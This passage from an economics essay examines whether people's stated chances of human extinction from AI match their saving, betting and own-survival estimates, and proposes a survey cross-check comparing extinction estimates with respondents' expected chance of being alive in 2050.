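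Another objection, from Nicholas Decker as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, is that growth brings better things to buy as well as more of them. If AI will produce treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more in twenty years than it is now, so people have a reason to wait to spend it.

Fear of losing work can also raise saving. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumed that AI would take over all human work and that richer households would control more of the AI. In the model, each household saves more to secure a larger share. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, because lenders want compensation for giving up wealth that would have bought them a share of AI. High interest rates can therefore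 accompany high saving, whereas fear of extinction would lower saving. The surveys also disagreed on whether people who worry about losing their jobs to AI save more or less.

| What someone expects from AI | Likely effect on saving today |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Lower |
| Riches for everyone | Lower |
| Loss of their own job, or a race to own AI | Higher |
| Much better things to buy later | Higher |

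The same person can believe all four to some degree. If she gives extinction a 15% chance and losing her career to AI a 40% chance, she may sincerely fear extinction and still save more than her neighbour. Researchers who ask only about extinction would wrongly count her saving as evidence against her answer.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets correct many errors because people who spot them can make money, but this works badly for extinction risk. An investor who thinks others are too calm could bet that interest rates will rise, but she benefits only if other investors become frightened early enough for her to spend the winnings. Interest rates could therefore stay low even if some well-informed investors were very worried.

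Paying the pessimist up front solves part of the problem, as in the 2011 experiment with believers in a doomsday prophecy. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Yudkowsky received $100 and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around in 2030. Leaving interest aside, he gains on average if the chance of extinction by then is above 50%. But someone might risk $100 just to make a point in public, and with a larger bet Caplan would have to trust that Yudkowsky will still have the money in 2030.

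Anyone with savings can make a similar bet without a partner by spending them, so how much people save is a better test of whether their extinction estimates are sincere than the lack of large bets on extinction.

### People who say they have stopped saving

A few people who work on AI say they have done this. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares stopped paying into his retirement account because he expects AI to kill everyone. He puts the chance above 50% that humanity has less than ten years left. His estimate is close to the one in the last row of the table, at which a sincere person would stop saving altogether, so his behaviour fits his estimate.

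Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes how the family of Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, took an expensive extra holiday, partly because they were not saving for one very large future expense. They expected economic upheaval, not extinction, but a researcher who didn't know their reasons could easily have counted them as expecting extinction.

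Others have changed less. One contributor to the online discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving for retirement but spending more freely and throwing more parties. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and both people who replied argued for continuing to save. One pointed out that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%.

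That is true, but it doesn't justify saving as usual. An 80% chance of extinction within two years means a hazard rate of about 0.8 a year. With *γ* = 2, the best plan would still leave money for the third year, but spending would start very high and fall by about a third each year.

These anecdotes show that some people will give up a comfortable old age because of what they expect from AI, but they come from people who chose to talk about their finances, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Soares has thought about extinction for years and made it his career, so we can infer little from his example about someone who says 50% to a pollster after ten seconds' thought.

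### Checking the answer against one's own survival

A simpler test is to compare a person's extinction estimate with her estimate of her own survival. Extinction by 2050 would kill her too, so if she gives it a 30% chance, she can't consistently give herself more than a 70% chance of being alive in 2050. This comparison doesn't depend on interest rates, impatience or hopes of getting rich.

Her answer should usually be lower than that, because she could also die of something else. Suppose a 25-year-old would have a 95% chance of reaching 2050 if humanity survived. Her overall chance is then 95% of the chance that humanity survives:

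| Her chance of extinction by 2050 | Highest consistent chance of being alive in 2050 | Chance after allowing for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 30% | 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% |

The predicted effect is large enough to find in an ordinary survey. People who put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 30% instead of 0% should put their own chance of living to 2050 28 points lower, whereas believing in a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 lowers the saving rate by less than 2 points. The test works best with young adults, who have little other reason to expect to die by 2050. An 80-year-old who gives herself a 5% chance of living that long will pass the test whatever she thinks about AI.

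It also builds on the survival question, whose answers modestly predict deaths and fall when people get bad news about their health. If a belief in extinction is real enough to affect a person's plans, it should affect this answer too. Growiec and Prettner show that, for a purely selfish person, the risk of her own death and the risk of extinction reduce the value of the future in the same way. So someone who doesn't count extinction when judging her own chances of survival has no selfish reason to save less because of it.

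Parents and others who want to leave money behind still have a reason to save if they expect to die early, because their heirs can spend the money. Extinction would remove that reason. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a family that replaces each generation with an equally large one discounts the future only for the risk of extinction. An extinction estimate may therefore affect a parent's saving more than an equal risk of dying while their children survive.

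No well-known survey appears to have published this cross-check for extinction from AI, though a smaller study may have done so. Researchers who run it should ask people about their own survival before asking about extinction, with other questions in between, because people who see the two questions together may adjust one answer to fit the other. They should also ask people for their chance of being alive in 2050 if humanity survives. Gloomy people may give low survival answers whatever they think of AI, and researchers could use this extra question to identify them.

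A contradiction between someone's extinction estimate and their expectations for their own life would not prove that the estimate merely expressed a mood, because people often fail to apply a general risk to themselves. Many Americans failed to do so with terrorism in 2001. They may have had a reason, such as living far from any likely target, but no such reason could apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

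Interviewers could therefore point out the contradiction and ask which answer the person wants to change. Suppose she gave a 30% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of her own survival. If she cuts the 30% to 3%, she probably never believed it. If she lowers her own chance of survival instead, she may have meant the 30% but not thought about what it implied for her.
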